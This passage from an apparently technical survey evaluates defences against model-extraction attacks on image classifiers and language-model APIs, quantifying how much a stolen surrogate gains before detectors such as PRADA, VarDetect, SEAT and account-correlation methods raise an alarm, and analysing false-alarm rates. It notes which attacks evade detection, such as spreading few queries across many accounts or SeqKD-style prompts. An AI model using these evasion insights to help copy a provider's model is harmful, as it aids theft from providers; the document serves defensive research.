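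A later attacker can skip that search by reusing the published questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the developers replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 for the follow-up model, s1.1. The same approach would take about 1,000 queries against a hosted victim. The work of choosing the questions would have been done under somebody else's account, perhaps with another provider.

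How much a surrogate can learn from so few examples seems to depend on what it learned in pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions as correct, so the surrogate cannot have improved just by memorising right answers. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH from 817 training examples, and argues that this works only if pretraining has already supplied the necessary knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes a chapter on s1, likewise interprets the s1 result to mean that the ability was latent in the pretrained model. If they are right, 1,000 examples may be enough to draw out mathematical reasoning from a strong starting model but far too few to transfer facts it has never learned. The earlier imitations of ChatGPT, which matched its style but got facts wrong, are consistent with this.

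The s1 comparison also does not show how much the gain depended on using Gemini. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on DeepSeek-R1's traces with training on the model's own traces, and the model's own gave better results even though DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model. The models in that experiment had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so they may have had less left to learn from it. Training one of them on 200, 500 and 800 of the s1 examples gave AIME scores of 50.0%, 50.0% and 46.7%, a difference of one problem. The additional examples mostly shortened its reasoning.

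Higher scores have so far taken many more examples, though the number depends heavily on which model produced the traces. Muennighoff and colleagues list two other 32-billion-parameter models, each trained on 17,000 examples. Sky-T1, trained on traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-preview, scored 43.3% on AIME, below s1, while Bespoke-32B, trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.3%. DeepSeek's own distilled model scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples. *Ring-Zero* (2026) then improved on the results from DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples by using 100,000 traces from a new model that divides its reasoning into clear steps. A provider whose model produces unusually clear reasoning traces may therefore have to detect extraction several times sooner than the older figures suggest.

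## What the attacker already holds when the alarm sounds

An evaluation can combine detection delay with the attacker budget by measuring how good the surrogate is at the moment of the alarm. Suppose the provider stops answering at that point. Let D be the detection delay, N the number of queries in the same attack without a detector, and Q(n) the surrogate's quality after n queries, where Q(0) is the quality the attacker could reach without the victim. The share of the attacker's gain that the alarm prevents is:

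$$P=\frac{Q(N)-Q(D)}{Q(N)-Q(0)}$$

P is 1 if the attacker is no better off than before the first query, and 0 if the attacker already has everything the full attack would have delivered. A missed attack also gives P = 0, because the attacker completes all N queries. An average of P can therefore include missed attacks without arbitrarily assigning them a delay.

Evaluations need to report Q(D) alongside P. If the surrogate is still improving when the experiment ends, using a longer attack as the reference raises P, even though the attacker holds the same surrogate at the alarm. And an attacker who needs 80% agreement only cares whether Q(D) has reached 80%.

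### PRADA: one alarm, two goals

Juuti and colleagues estimate what the attacker holds at the alarm from surrogates trained only on the natural seed images, not on the exact queries that preceded each alarm. They do this because most alarms come soon after the attacker starts altering images. For the digits, this leaves out the last 20 to 40 answers, so the estimate is probably a little low.

The table applies the formula to their results. Targeted transferability is the percentage of adversarial examples that make the victim give the intended wrong answer. The baseline for agreement is random guessing, which gives 10% for ten digits and 2.3% for 43 traffic signs. For targeted transferability on the digits, the baseline is 1.0%, the rate at which random noise of the same maximum size produced the intended wrong answer. There is no such measurement for the signs, so the shares for targeted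 transferability on the signs assume a baseline of zero and are minimums.

| Victim and attack | Agreement, seeds only | Agreement, full attack | Gain prevented | Targeted, seeds only | Targeted, full attack | Gain prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Papernot | 40.0% | 95.1% | 65% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 98% |
| Digits, T-RND | 82.9% | 97.9% | 17% | 6.5% | 39.3% | 86% |
| Signs, Papernot | 4.8% | 16.9% | 83% | 2.4% | 41.1% | at least 94% |
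| Signs, T-RND | 32.0% | 47.6% | 34% | 16.9% | 84.8% | at least 80% |
| Signs, Color | 32.0% | 62.5% | 51% | 16.9% | 27.5% | at least 39% |

On the digits, PRADA's alarm against T-RND prevents only 17% of the agreement gain for an attacker who wants a working copy, but 86% of the gain for one who wants targeted adversarial examples. The Papernot attack sets off the alarm only about ten queries sooner, yet the share of the agreement gain prevented is nearly four times as large. Most of that difference comes from how the attackers train their surrogates, which PRADA cannot affect.

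On the traffic signs, Color is the best attack for agreement, and when the alarm sounds its surrogate has reached about half the agreement of the full attack. T-RND is the best attack for targeted adversarial examples. The 80% in the table applies only at PRADA's most sensitive setting. At the two lower thresholds PRADA missed this attack, so the attacker could finish it and reach 84.8%.

The formula has no useful meaning for the Tramèr attack on the digits, because the attack gained nothing that the alarm at query 5,560 could have prevented. Its full run reached 6.3% agreement, which is below random guessing, and 1.1% targeted transferability, which is about the same as random noise.

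An attacker who starts with more natural images has copied more of the model by the time the alarm sounds. With 50 images per class, Juuti and colleagues reached 93% agreement on the digits without using any altered images. An alarm shortly after the first altered image would prevent only about 6% of the gain in agreement.

These shares also assume a baseline of random guessing, which understates what the attacker could do alone. Someone who gathers ten images of each digit must already know which digit each image shows. The victim is right about 98% of the time, so its answers would differ from the attacker's own labels on about two of the 100 images. The attacker could therefore train almost the same surrogate without sending any queries. If Q(0) is about 82.9%, the alarm prevents nearly all of the gain in agreement instead of 17% of it.

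This higher baseline is better for judging a detector, because a detector can protect only what the victim contributes. An attacker who needs 80% agreement and has those 100 images doesn't need the victim. For a similar reason, Mei and colleagues exclude attackers who have enough images from the victim's training distribution to train a comparable model by other means. Random guessing remains a reasonable baseline for an attacker who can't label the queries independently.

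### VarDetect: what blocked attackers could still train

Pal and colleagues let VarDetect block attackers automatically, then trained surrogates on the answers the attackers had received before the block. They compared these with surrogates from attacks of 100,000 queries with no defence. The victim models classified images from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), GTSR (traffic signs) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

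The table shows three of the twelve attacks tested. The first sends random pixels, the second alters images from the victim's subject area, and the third uses active learning to choose unrelated photographs from ImageNet. The share of the gain prevented is measured in accuracy, again with random guessing as the baseline.

| Victim | Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, blocked | Gain prevented |
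|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Random pixels | 25.33% | 7.56% | all |
| Fashion-MNIST | Altered images | 84.66% | 75.50% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Unrelated photographs | 80.77% | 12.24% | 97% |
| GTSR | Random pixels | 69.10% | 5.19% | 96% |
| GTSR | Altered images | 90.44% | 54.07% | 41% |
| GTSR | Unrelated photographs | 84.45% | 6.74% | 95% |
| SVHN | Random pixels | 50.71% | 14.57% | 89% |
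| SVHN | Altered images | 71.12% | 41.38% | 49% |
| SVHN | Unrelated photographs | 82.49% | 15.67% | 92% |

The table above uses the paper's detailed results because the paper's summary table lists the photograph attack's transferability as its undefended accuracy for all three victims. For Fashion-MNIST, the summary table shows accuracy dropping from 81.10% to 12.24%, but in the detailed results 81.10% is the transferability and the undefended accuracy is 80.77%.

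Blocking worked very well against the photograph attack, which PRADA was not designed to catch. It worked much less well against attacks that use altered images, especially on Fashion-MNIST, where one blocked attacker's surrogate was only about five points less accurate than one trained on 10,000 undefended queries. The other four altered-image attacks produced similar surrogates on that dataset, with accuracies between 74% and 77%. This is probably because these attacks begin with images from the victim's subject area, which VarDetect should accept as benign, so the attacker collects useful answers before the altered images raise the measured distance.

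A person can label the clothing pictures that start an altered-image attack, so the attacker could probably have reached some of the 75.50% without the victim. But an attacker who sends a photograph of a dog to a clothing classifier can get the answer only from the victim.

The figures for blocked attackers come from one method of training on the answers, and another method might do better, as it did on the digits. Pal and colleagues also don't list how many queries each attacker had sent when blocked, so their tables show quality at the alarm but not the detection delay.

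The threshold for blocking is uncertain, because it is 0.25 in the text but 0.5 in the captions of the detailed tables. At 0.25, VarDetect would also have flagged one of the two kinds of benign user on the clothing and traffic-sign classifiers.

Blocking reduced transferability less than it reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. The next table gives the transferability figures.

| Victim | Random pixels, undefended → blocked | Altered images, undefended → blocked | Unrelated photographs, undefended → blocked |
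|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60.74% → 42.35% | 68.73% → 63.13% | 81.10% → 55.79% |
| GTSR | 84.51% → 13.61% | 80.81% → 68.53% | 93.96% → 37.94% |
| SVHN | 82.51% → 31.54% | 82.30% → 53.52% | 92.57% → 26.87% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without a zero-query baseline, which the paper does not give. The blocked random-pixel surrogate for Fashion-MNIST classified only 7.56% of test images correctly, worse than guessing, yet 42.35% of the adversarial examples crafted on it fooled the victim. Image changes of that size may often fool this victim whatever the surrogate has learned. With 42.35% as the baseline, blocking prevented about 21% of the transferability gain from altered images and 65% of the gain from unrelated photographs. With a baseline of zero, it prevented only 8% and 31%.

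On SVHN, one altered-image attack achieved higher transferability when VarDetect blocked it (50.02%) than after 100,000 undefended queries (39.75%). An attacker would keep the early surrogate, so Q(N), like any point on a budget curve, should refer to the best surrogate obtainable with up to N queries.

### Language models that gain early

Khilar reports "capability held at first detection" for language models. In the simulated campaign, 50 accounts together send 1,640 mathematics prompts a week, and the detectors check the traffic weekly. Before training, the surrogate, a small open model called SmolLM2-360M, solves 3.5% of 400 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. Its score rises by 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 queries, 10.4 with 3,000 and 15.9 with 10,000.

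All three of Khilar's main detectors typically caught this campaign in the first week, when the attacker had gained about 8.8 points. An alarm at that point prevents about 45% of the gain from the full 10,000-query attack. A stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, delayed the alarm to the third week for the two detectors Khilar tested with it. By then the attacker had gained about 12.7 points, leaving only 20% of the full gain to prevent. Khilar seems to have interpolated both figures, since they lie on straight lines between the measured points when the number of queries is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

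The reference budget matters because the surrogate was still improving at 10,000 queries. At 1,640 queries a week, the campaign would reach that number in just over six weeks. A longer campaign would probably improve the surrogate further, which would raise P without changing what the attacker held in week one.

If the attacker's model already has most of the skill, even the first-week alarm is too late. Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small open model, could solve about a third of the GSM8K problems before the attack. It gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and 8.6 from 900, a difference within the variation between training runs. Khilar interprets the gain as the model learning the answer format. An attacker who spread 100 prompts over 50 accounts would send only two from each, so almost any alarm would come after the attacker had the full benefit.

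The answers in these campaigns come from public datasets rather than a live victim, so an attacker could get the same gain by downloading the data, without sending any queries. The experiment therefore estimates how much a victim's answers might help an attacker, assuming they are about as useful as the datasets' answers and the attacker can't get them elsewhere.

The 1,000-example experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues suggests a similar problem for the text detector of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues argue that monitoring can catch extraction before the attacker completes a full substitute, but their standard window is 1,500 queries. If one account sent the 1,000 published questions to a hosted reasoning model and the provider checked accounts separately, the attacker would have enough data to train on. The detector would still need another 500 queries to fill its window. If the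 attacker gained as much as in the original experiment, P would be 0.

### Where the two measurements stay apart

Other evaluations rarely allow this calculation. Estimating the stolen model's quality at the alarm from HODA's or FDINet's detection rates requires a budget curve for the same victim and attack, measured at small numbers of queries, and such measurements are scarce. HODA's best-known result is for 100 queries and FDINet's is for 50, while the CIFAR-10 budget curves in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments start at 1,000 queries and the undefended results for VarDetect start at 10,000.

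D-ADD never stops an attack, so the surrogate's final accuracy, which Mei and colleagues report, has to replace Q(D) in the formula. This number is arguably more useful to a provider, but it does not show when the defence began to work.

The language-model benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes both detectors and trained surrogates but scores them separately. Two of its three query detectors, the 1,500-query text detector and SEAT, detected the questions that QEDKS generates. SeqKD takes its prompts from a fixed pool, and these were largely indistinguishable from benign queries. SeqKD's surrogate was also two points more accurate after 1,000 queries, so an attacker who chose between the two for accuracy would also get the attack that is harder to detect.

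A provider could also try to estimate Q(D) while an attack is running. Yao and colleagues describe an earlier system, Extraction Monitor, that trains stand-in models on each customer's queries or measures how much of the feature space those queries cover. The alarm then depends on how much a customer could have learned rather than on how unusual the queries look. Yao and colleagues object that the stand-in models use a lot of memory and that the system may raise many false alarms, since an honest customer's queries can also reveal a lot about a model. The estimate would also be too low for an attacker who trains better stand-in models than the provider does, as both digit attacks show.

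### What a late alarm is still good for

An alarm can limit further losses even if the attacker already has a useful surrogate. Khilar cites Anthropic's report of a campaign that drew more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. At that rate, the attacker would need less than six days to match the 16 million exchanges of the three earlier campaigns combined. Closing the accounts one day sooner could therefore deny the attacker nearly 3 million exchanges. It would also protect capabilities that the campaign had not yet targeted and models that the provider released later.

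Blocking is most effective when the attacker can't open another account. Juuti and colleagues note that it would work well for a protected model running on a single customer's device. With a hosted model, a campaign can continue through accounts that the detector has not flagged. Almost every account flagged by one of Khilar's detectors belonged to the campaign, but the detector flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. If the provider closed only the flagged accounts, more than two thirds of the campaign's accounts would remain open.

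Knowing some of a campaign's accounts can help the provider find the rest. In another of Khilar's experiments, the provider knew 30% of a campaign's accounts and added those whose queries were most closely correlated with theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, although the test assumed the provider knew how many accounts were involved.

The provider can also slow down flagged accounts in randomly chosen weeks and check whether their work moves to other accounts. Where the detector had flagged about half the accounts, this test caught every simulated campaign that reassigned the work. Campaigns that dropped the work instead lost 40% of their throughput. But the test takes twelve weeks, and an honest team that shared its work between accounts raised a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs.

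After the alarm, the provider could return false answers instead of closing the account. Juuti and colleagues suggest giving the second or third most likely class, which might convince an attacker that an altered image has crossed a boundary between classes when it has not. This could make the final surrogate worse than the one the attacker held at the alarm. But an attacker who becomes suspicious can retrain using only the answers received before the alarm.

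After an alarm, the provider has reason to preserve the account records and exchanges as evidence for attribution. These can show that certain accounts sent coordinated queries, but not that anyone trained a model on the answers. A company evaluating a model through several accounts can leave a similar record, and Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement. The provider's terms of service may allow it to close an account on that evidence, but a legal claim over a copied model would probably need evidence from the copy.

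Methods for linking a suspect model to its victim are not yet reliable for language models. Some hide a signal in the victim's answers and look for it in the suspect model. A provider who starts adding the signal after a late alarm can trace only the answers the attacker collects from then on. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods on surrogates trained on marked answers. ADFP often found no signal, and the score from Radioactivity sometimes moved in the wrong direction. GINSEW worked most clearly on surrogates from QEDKS.

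DuFFin compares how the two models answer a set of test questions. It doesn't need marked answers, so it could be used after a late alarm. It recognised surrogates from QEDKS but did not reliably rank those from SeqKD or SODA above unrelated models. SeqKD is also the attack whose queries the detectors struggled to distinguish from benign traffic, so a provider could miss the extraction while it was happening and be unable to prove it afterwards.

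## False-alarm rates and the streams that stand for benign users

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign units that a detector flags, so it depends on whether the unit is a query, a window of queries, an account's whole stream or a week of a service's traffic. Suppose 100 honest customers each send 100 windows of queries. A detector that flags one window from every customer has a false-alarm rate of 1% per window and 100% per customer. If it instead flagged every window from one customer and none from the others, both rates would be 1%.

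If a detector flags a share p of all benign windows and every customer sends m windows, the share q of customers who receive at least one false alarm lies between two limits:

$$p\leq q\leq \min(1,\,mp)$$

The lower limit applies when the false alarms fall on as few customers as possible, and the upper limit when they fall on as many as possible. If every window had the same chance p of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, q would be:

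$$q=1-(1-p)^m$$

### PRADA's chunks of 50 queries

Juuti and colleagues measured PRADA's false alarms by simulating 30 honest clients, 15 for the digit classifier and 15 for the traffic-sign classifier. They had each client send 6,000 images, split these queries into 120 chunks of 50, and counted a chunk as a false alarm if PRADA raised at least one alert in it. They also ran five tests with series of road-sign photographs.

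On the digits, PRADA flagged no chunks at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.96. On the road signs, it flagged no chunks at 0.87 and 0.6% of chunks at 0.90. The published rate at 0.94 is 0.1%, but that figure excludes the road-sign series.

Each client has 120 chunks, and the false-alarm rate is 0.6% per chunk. If the chunks were independent, PRADA would flag 1 − 0.994¹²⁰, or about 51%, of honest clients at least once.

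The chunks are not independent, because PRADA adds each new distance to the client's record and repeats its test on the whole record. By query 3,000, another 50 queries add less than 2% to the record, so the test result barely changes between chunks. A client whose result is below the threshold in one chunk will probably stay below it for a while, and one whose result is well above it may never set off an alarm. False alarms should therefore come in long runs from a few clients, which would put the share of clients affected below 51%.

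The published rates don't show how many streams PRADA flagged. The 15 sign clients and the five road-sign tests produced about 2,400 chunks, so 0.6% is about 14 flagged chunks. Those could all have come from one of the 20 streams or from 14 different ones, so PRADA flagged between 5% and 70% of the streams. At the 0.94 setting, the remaining 15 clients produced 1,800 chunks, so a rate that rounds to 0.1% means one or two flagged chunks. One or two honest clients therefore set off an alarm. A provider that closed accounts at the first alarm would have shut out about 7% or 13% of these clients, even though the published false-alarm rate was 0.1%.

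PRADA measures detection and false alarms over different numbers of queries. It counts an attack as caught if an alarm comes at any point in the attack's full run, which is over 100,000 queries for most of the attacks, but it calculates the false-alarm rate over only 50 queries at a time from an honest client. A fair comparison would count how many honest streams and how many attack streams PRADA flags within the same number of queries.

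The zeros also come partly from how Juuti and colleagues chose the thresholds. They recommend that a provider run PRADA on benign traffic for a while and pick the highest threshold that raises no false alarms. The thresholds of 0.96 for the digits and 0.87 for the signs are the ones that gave no false alarms on the simulated clients, so results from those clients can't show how often new customers would trigger false alarms.

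### The simulated honest users

Most of PRADA's benign clients send images drawn at random from a dataset. Some use the same source as the victim's training data, and others use a similar one, such as digits from the US Postal Service, or Belgian traffic signs for a victim trained on German ones. The similar sources are a useful check because real customers rarely have images from the victim's own dataset. But random draws don't reproduce the relation that often exists between a real customer's consecutive images.

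Ten of the 30 clients send images of random pixels. A paying customer has no obvious reason to do this, and these clients are unlikely to set off an alarm, because PRADA's test is based on the mathematics of random points in a bounded space. Pal and colleagues treat the same kind of stream as an attack when they evaluate VarDetect, and the Tramèr attack begins with 5,000 such images. An alarm on random pixels would therefore count as a false alarm in PRADA's evaluation but as a correct detection in VarDetect's.

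Clients that are easy to recognize as benign also lower the average false-alarm rate. Juuti and colleagues report that Belgian signs and random pixels caused no false alarms even at high thresholds. If those thresholds include 0.90, the other two kinds of stream, German signs and road-sign series, averaged about 1.2%, twice the published figure.

The road-sign stream is the only one of PRADA's benign streams modelled on a particular use. A self-driving car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so Juuti and colleagues took 207 series of 30 photographs, shuffled the order of the signs and sent all 6,210 images to the classifier. Photographs of the same sign are much closer together than photographs of different signs, so their distances depart from a normal distribution even without an attack. This explains the many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94. A provider with such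 customers would need a lower threshold, at which PRADA would miss the T-RND attack.

VarDetect's evaluation has two kinds of honest user. One sends test images from the classes in the victim model's training data, and the other sends similar images from classes outside it, such as a new traffic sign. To create the second, Pal and colleagues left out half of the classes when they trained the classifier and VarDetect's autoencoder. This user is fairly realistic, since a customer may not know exactly which signs a model was trained on.

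Pal and colleagues report only whether each user set off an alarm, so their results are not rates. At a threshold of 0.5, neither user set off an alarm on any of the three datasets. At 0.25, the user with unfamiliar classes set one off on the clothing and traffic-sign datasets but not on the house-number dataset.

The paper gives both 0.25 and 0.5 as the threshold for its blocking experiment, which considered only honest users with familiar classes. It is also inconsistent about the attacks that mix in ordinary queries. The main text reports that a threshold of 0.25 caught every attack at an attack fraction of 15% except one on the traffic signs, and the appendix reports the same result, with the same exception, for 0.5. If VarDetect blocked attackers at 0.25, the threshold that produced the reported damage to their surrogates might also block honest users on two of the three datasets. This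 is uncertain because the blocking experiment used models trained on all the classes, and the same threshold may be stricter or looser with a different autoencoder.

Mei and colleagues show how much the choice of benign users can affect the result. They call benign queries from the victim's own test set "overly idealized" and add users whose images come from other collections. The digit classifier receives Postal Service digits (USPS), and the CIFAR-10 classifier receives images of everyday objects and animals from STL-10. Some of these users send only three or seven classes, as a customer with a narrow interest would.

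The table gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attack queries. The attacker always sends clothing images to the digit classifier and CIFAR-100 images to the CIFAR-10 classifier, so for each victim only the honest users change.

| Victim | Honest users' images | D-ADD's detector | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Victim's own test set | 0.00% | 95.64% |
| Digits | USPS, ten digits | 1.99% | 100.00% |
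| Digits | USPS, seven digits | 3.38% | 98.03% |
| Digits | USPS, three digits | 5.83% | 25.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Victim's own test set | 0.03% | 95.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | 5.69% | 49.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, seven classes | 4.85% | 81.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | 3.03% | 20.43% |

On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate of D-ADD's detector rises from 0.03% to 5.69% when the honest users' images come from another dataset. When D-ADD raises a false alarm, an honest user gets a random label.

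PRADA's false-alarm rates are high partly because the attacker sends natural images, which PRADA was not designed to catch, so it needs a very sensitive threshold to reach 95% detection. These rates don't contradict the zero false alarms that Juuti and colleagues found on Postal Service digits, because the thresholds differ. But PRADA's rate also varies from 20% to 100% with the choice of honest user, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. When the honest user sends only three of the ten digits, PRADA's rate falls and that of D-ADD's detector rises.

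### Public text as honest traffic

To test their text detector, Liu and colleagues take benign queries from data for the victim's task wherever they can, including reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, film reviews and news items. For an attack on medical knowledge, they use medicine-related prompts from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT.

Each test therefore models a service whose honest customers all send one kind of text. The past traffic used to set the threshold and the new traffic used to measure false alarms come from the same dataset, split 80% to 20%. A general-purpose API has a much wider mix of customers, and the mix changes over time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that traffic may drift and that they did not test production API traffic.

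Khilar measured drift in WildChat and found that thresholds set on early weeks to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 12% of later weeks. The degree to which honest accounts' queries moved together also doubled between two periods of the same log. An unchanged detector that looks for coordinated accounts could therefore raise more false alarms in the second period.

WildChat is also an imperfect substitute for API traffic because it records people chatting, whereas API customers often run scripts and batch jobs. Khilar treats each hashed IP address as one account, which merges people who share an address.

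### Honest jobs that look like extraction

Much ordinary API use is repetitive or systematic. A company that runs regression tests, for example, sends the same inputs after every change to its software. If the inputs are images, each repeated image is at distance zero from its earlier copy, provided PRADA has kept that copy. Several test runs should therefore produce a spike in the distances, which is the pattern PRADA looks for.

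A retailer that sends its whole catalogue to an image classifier may produce something like the road-sign series, with several similar photographs of each product and large differences between products. The queries may also cover many classes quickly, so a detector that measures how much of the input space a client has explored could flag the retailer, as Juuti and colleagues warn.

Many users may also share one key. The developer of a photo app might send all its customers' pictures through a single account, combining unrelated streams into one. Pal and colleagues assume that each account belongs to one person. They note that their mixed streams also cover a shared account where some users are attackers, but they don't test a shared account where all users are honest.

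Bulk labelling is harder still to distinguish from extraction. A customer with an archive of unlabelled photographs sends each of them once and stores the answers, just as an attacker using Knockoff Nets would. The only difference may be whether the customer later trains a competing model on the answers, which a query detector can't observe.

Khilar shows what such lookalikes cost a detector. Suppose honest groups whose queries follow exactly the same pattern as a campaign appear in a share π of weeks, independently of the other traffic. A test that catches a share β of campaigns must then also flag a share β of the weeks with lookalikes. These false alarms alone occur in πβ of all honest weeks, so if the overall false-alarm rate may not exceed α:

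$$\pi\beta\leq\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta\leq\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If lookalikes appear in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test based on the queries can catch more than 10% of these campaigns.

Khilar also tested a benign workload in which groups of 3 or 10 accounts worked through the GSM8K test questions, as a company comparing models might. These groups set off the alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation campaigns did. Khilar concludes that the detector responds to a coordinated shift in topic, not to extraction as such. Similar coordination can occur when hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, or when a company's script sends prompts from one template through several accounts.

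The text tests contain a similar ambiguity. In one, SQuAD questions stand for honest traffic, and SQuAD prompts inside a template stand for the Model Leeching attack. An honest customer whose software adds a fixed instruction to every question would send traffic much like the attack's. Liu and colleagues' detector caught every window that consisted only of this attack, but the test doesn't measure how many such customers the detector would also flag.

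### How much zero false alarms can establish

An evaluation that finds no false alarms still allows for a true rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent benign units is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For n above about 20, this is close to 3/n. Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 independent benign units with no alarms.

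| Benign units without an alarm | Number | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| One VarDetect user on one dataset | 1 | 95% |
| Windows in the 2026 language-model benchmark | 4 | 53% |
| PRADA's clients on the digits | 15 | 18% |
| Weeks in Khilar's test | 24 | 12% |
| Windows in Khilar's test, if independent | 960 | 0.3% |
| PRADA's chunks on the digits, if independent | 1,800 | 0.2% |

The 53% comes from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that follows extraction from the first query to the finished surrogate. It has 1,000 benign queries in 20 windows of 50. Sixteen windows set each detector's threshold and the other four measure false alarms, so the measured rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. PRADA flagged one of the four windows, and the MMD detector and SEAT flagged none. PRADA's published rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 81%. The benchmark reports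 that 25% once for each of two attacks, but both entries use the same benign windows.

Sixteen windows are also too few to set a threshold precisely. PRADA's threshold in this benchmark is the 95th percentile of the benign scores, which with 16 scores lies between the two highest. A new benign window would exceed it about 6% to 12% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. The rate for any one threshold could be much higher or lower, depending on which 16 windows were used to set it.

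The choice of unit also affects this bound, which holds only if the units are independent. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but those windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week contain much of the same news, coursework and other topics. Khilar therefore counts weeks instead of windows, which raises the limit from 0.3% to about 12%.

Queries from PRADA's clients overlap too. Five of the clients each drew 6,000 images from the same digit test set of 10,000, so any two had about 3,600 images in common. The 15 clients provide less evidence than 15 unrelated customers would, so the 18% in the table is probably too low.

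The benign windows also overlap heavily in the test of Liu and colleagues' text detector. For each attack and random seed, they draw 50 windows of 1,500 queries, or 75,000 queries, from the 20% of the data reserved for them. SQuAD has just over 100,000 questions, so the reserved part has about 20,000, and each appears in between three and four windows on average.

Benign windows can depend strongly on each other. In the medical test, a comparison method based on Mahalanobis distance flagged an average of 33.3% of benign windows over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Rates of 0%, 0% and 100% give exactly these figures. The method apparently flagged all 50 benign windows with one seed and none with the other two, so the 150 windows provided little more information than three would.

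Four of the benign datasets in that study are each paired with two attacks, so its 14 combinations of attack and benign data are not 14 separate tests of benign traffic. For these four datasets, most of the false-alarm figures are the same for both attacks. Averaging over all 14 combinations therefore counts each of the four twice.

The text detector's false-alarm rate also depends on how many benign batches it compares each new window with. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from single comparisons, so about 5% of benign windows should trigger a false alarm. With one comparison per window, the rate is 5.3%. The detector usually averages over 20 batches, which makes the score vary less, and the rate falls to 0.3%. A provider who copied the threshold but made only one comparison to save time would get many more false alarms.

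### PRADA and SEAT on text

In the June 2026 study that introduced the text detector, Liu and colleagues also tested whether older detectors, in their original form, work on text. They kept each method's scoring and unit where possible, and each stream contained only benign queries or only extraction queries.

| Detector | False-alarm rate in the original paper | Benign text streams flagged | Attack text streams flagged |
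|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.0–0.6% of chunks | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| SEAT | below 0.05% of accounts | 14.3% | 15.0% |

PRADA flagged slightly more honest streams than attacks. SEAT flagged far fewer honest streams than PRADA did, but it flagged almost as few attacks as honest streams. An alarm from either detector therefore gave almost no information about whether a stream was extraction. If a study had reported only SEAT's 14.3%, readers might have thought the detector was usable with some tuning, because they would have needed both rates to see that it barely distinguished attacks from honest streams.

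PRADA's original and new false-alarm rates are less directly comparable than SEAT's, because PRADA's original rate counts chunks and its new one counts streams. Still, the change of unit probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Even if each false alarm had gone to a different client, PRADA would have flagged at most one or two of the 15 sign clients at its 0.1% setting. SEAT's rates both count accounts, and the new one is nearly 300 times as high.

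Part of the problem seems to be PRADA's decision rule, which raises an alarm only when distances between queries look less normally distributed than expected. Extraction queries in text can differ from honest traffic in either direction, and PRADA did better when Liu and colleagues recalibrated it on benign text and let it flag departures both ways. SEAT relies on pairs of similar images, and Liu and colleagues argue that extraction queries in text lack this structure. SEAT's original false-alarm rate came from 13 sets of image queries, so it doesn't show how SEAT would treat honest customers who send text.

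## What a false-alarm rate means for a large service

If attackers are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even though it hardly ever flags an honest customer. Before acting on a flagged account, an operator needs to know what share of flagged accounts belong to attackers. That share depends on how common attackers are on the service as well as on the false-alarm rate.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm only by the detector's accuracy and ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*,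 adds that the false-alarm rate an operator needs may sometimes be too low to attain.

### The share of alarms that are correct

Let r be the share of accounts that are extracting, β the detection rate and α the false-alarm rate, both per account. Among N accounts, the detector flags rβN attackers and (1 − r)αN honest customers. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore:

$$P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\beta}{r\beta+(1-r)\alpha}$$

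If one in a thousand of a service's million accounts is extracting the model, a detector that catches 95% of attackers flags 950 of the 1,000. The number of honest customers it flags depends on the false-alarm rate, α.

| False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% |
| 14% | 950 | 139,860 | 0.7% |

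Improving the detection rate barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all 1,000 attackers at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that share would rise only from 49% to 50%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 66%. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one honest account in 9,500, and for 99%, about one in 104,000.

The 14% row overstates SEAT's performance, because SEAT flagged only 15.0% of attack text streams, compared with 14.3% of benign ones. At those rates, 0.105% of alarms would be correct, barely more than the 0.1% expected from picking accounts at random.

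Operators don't know r, the share of attackers, and the result depends heavily on it. The next table varies r and keeps the detection rate at 95%.

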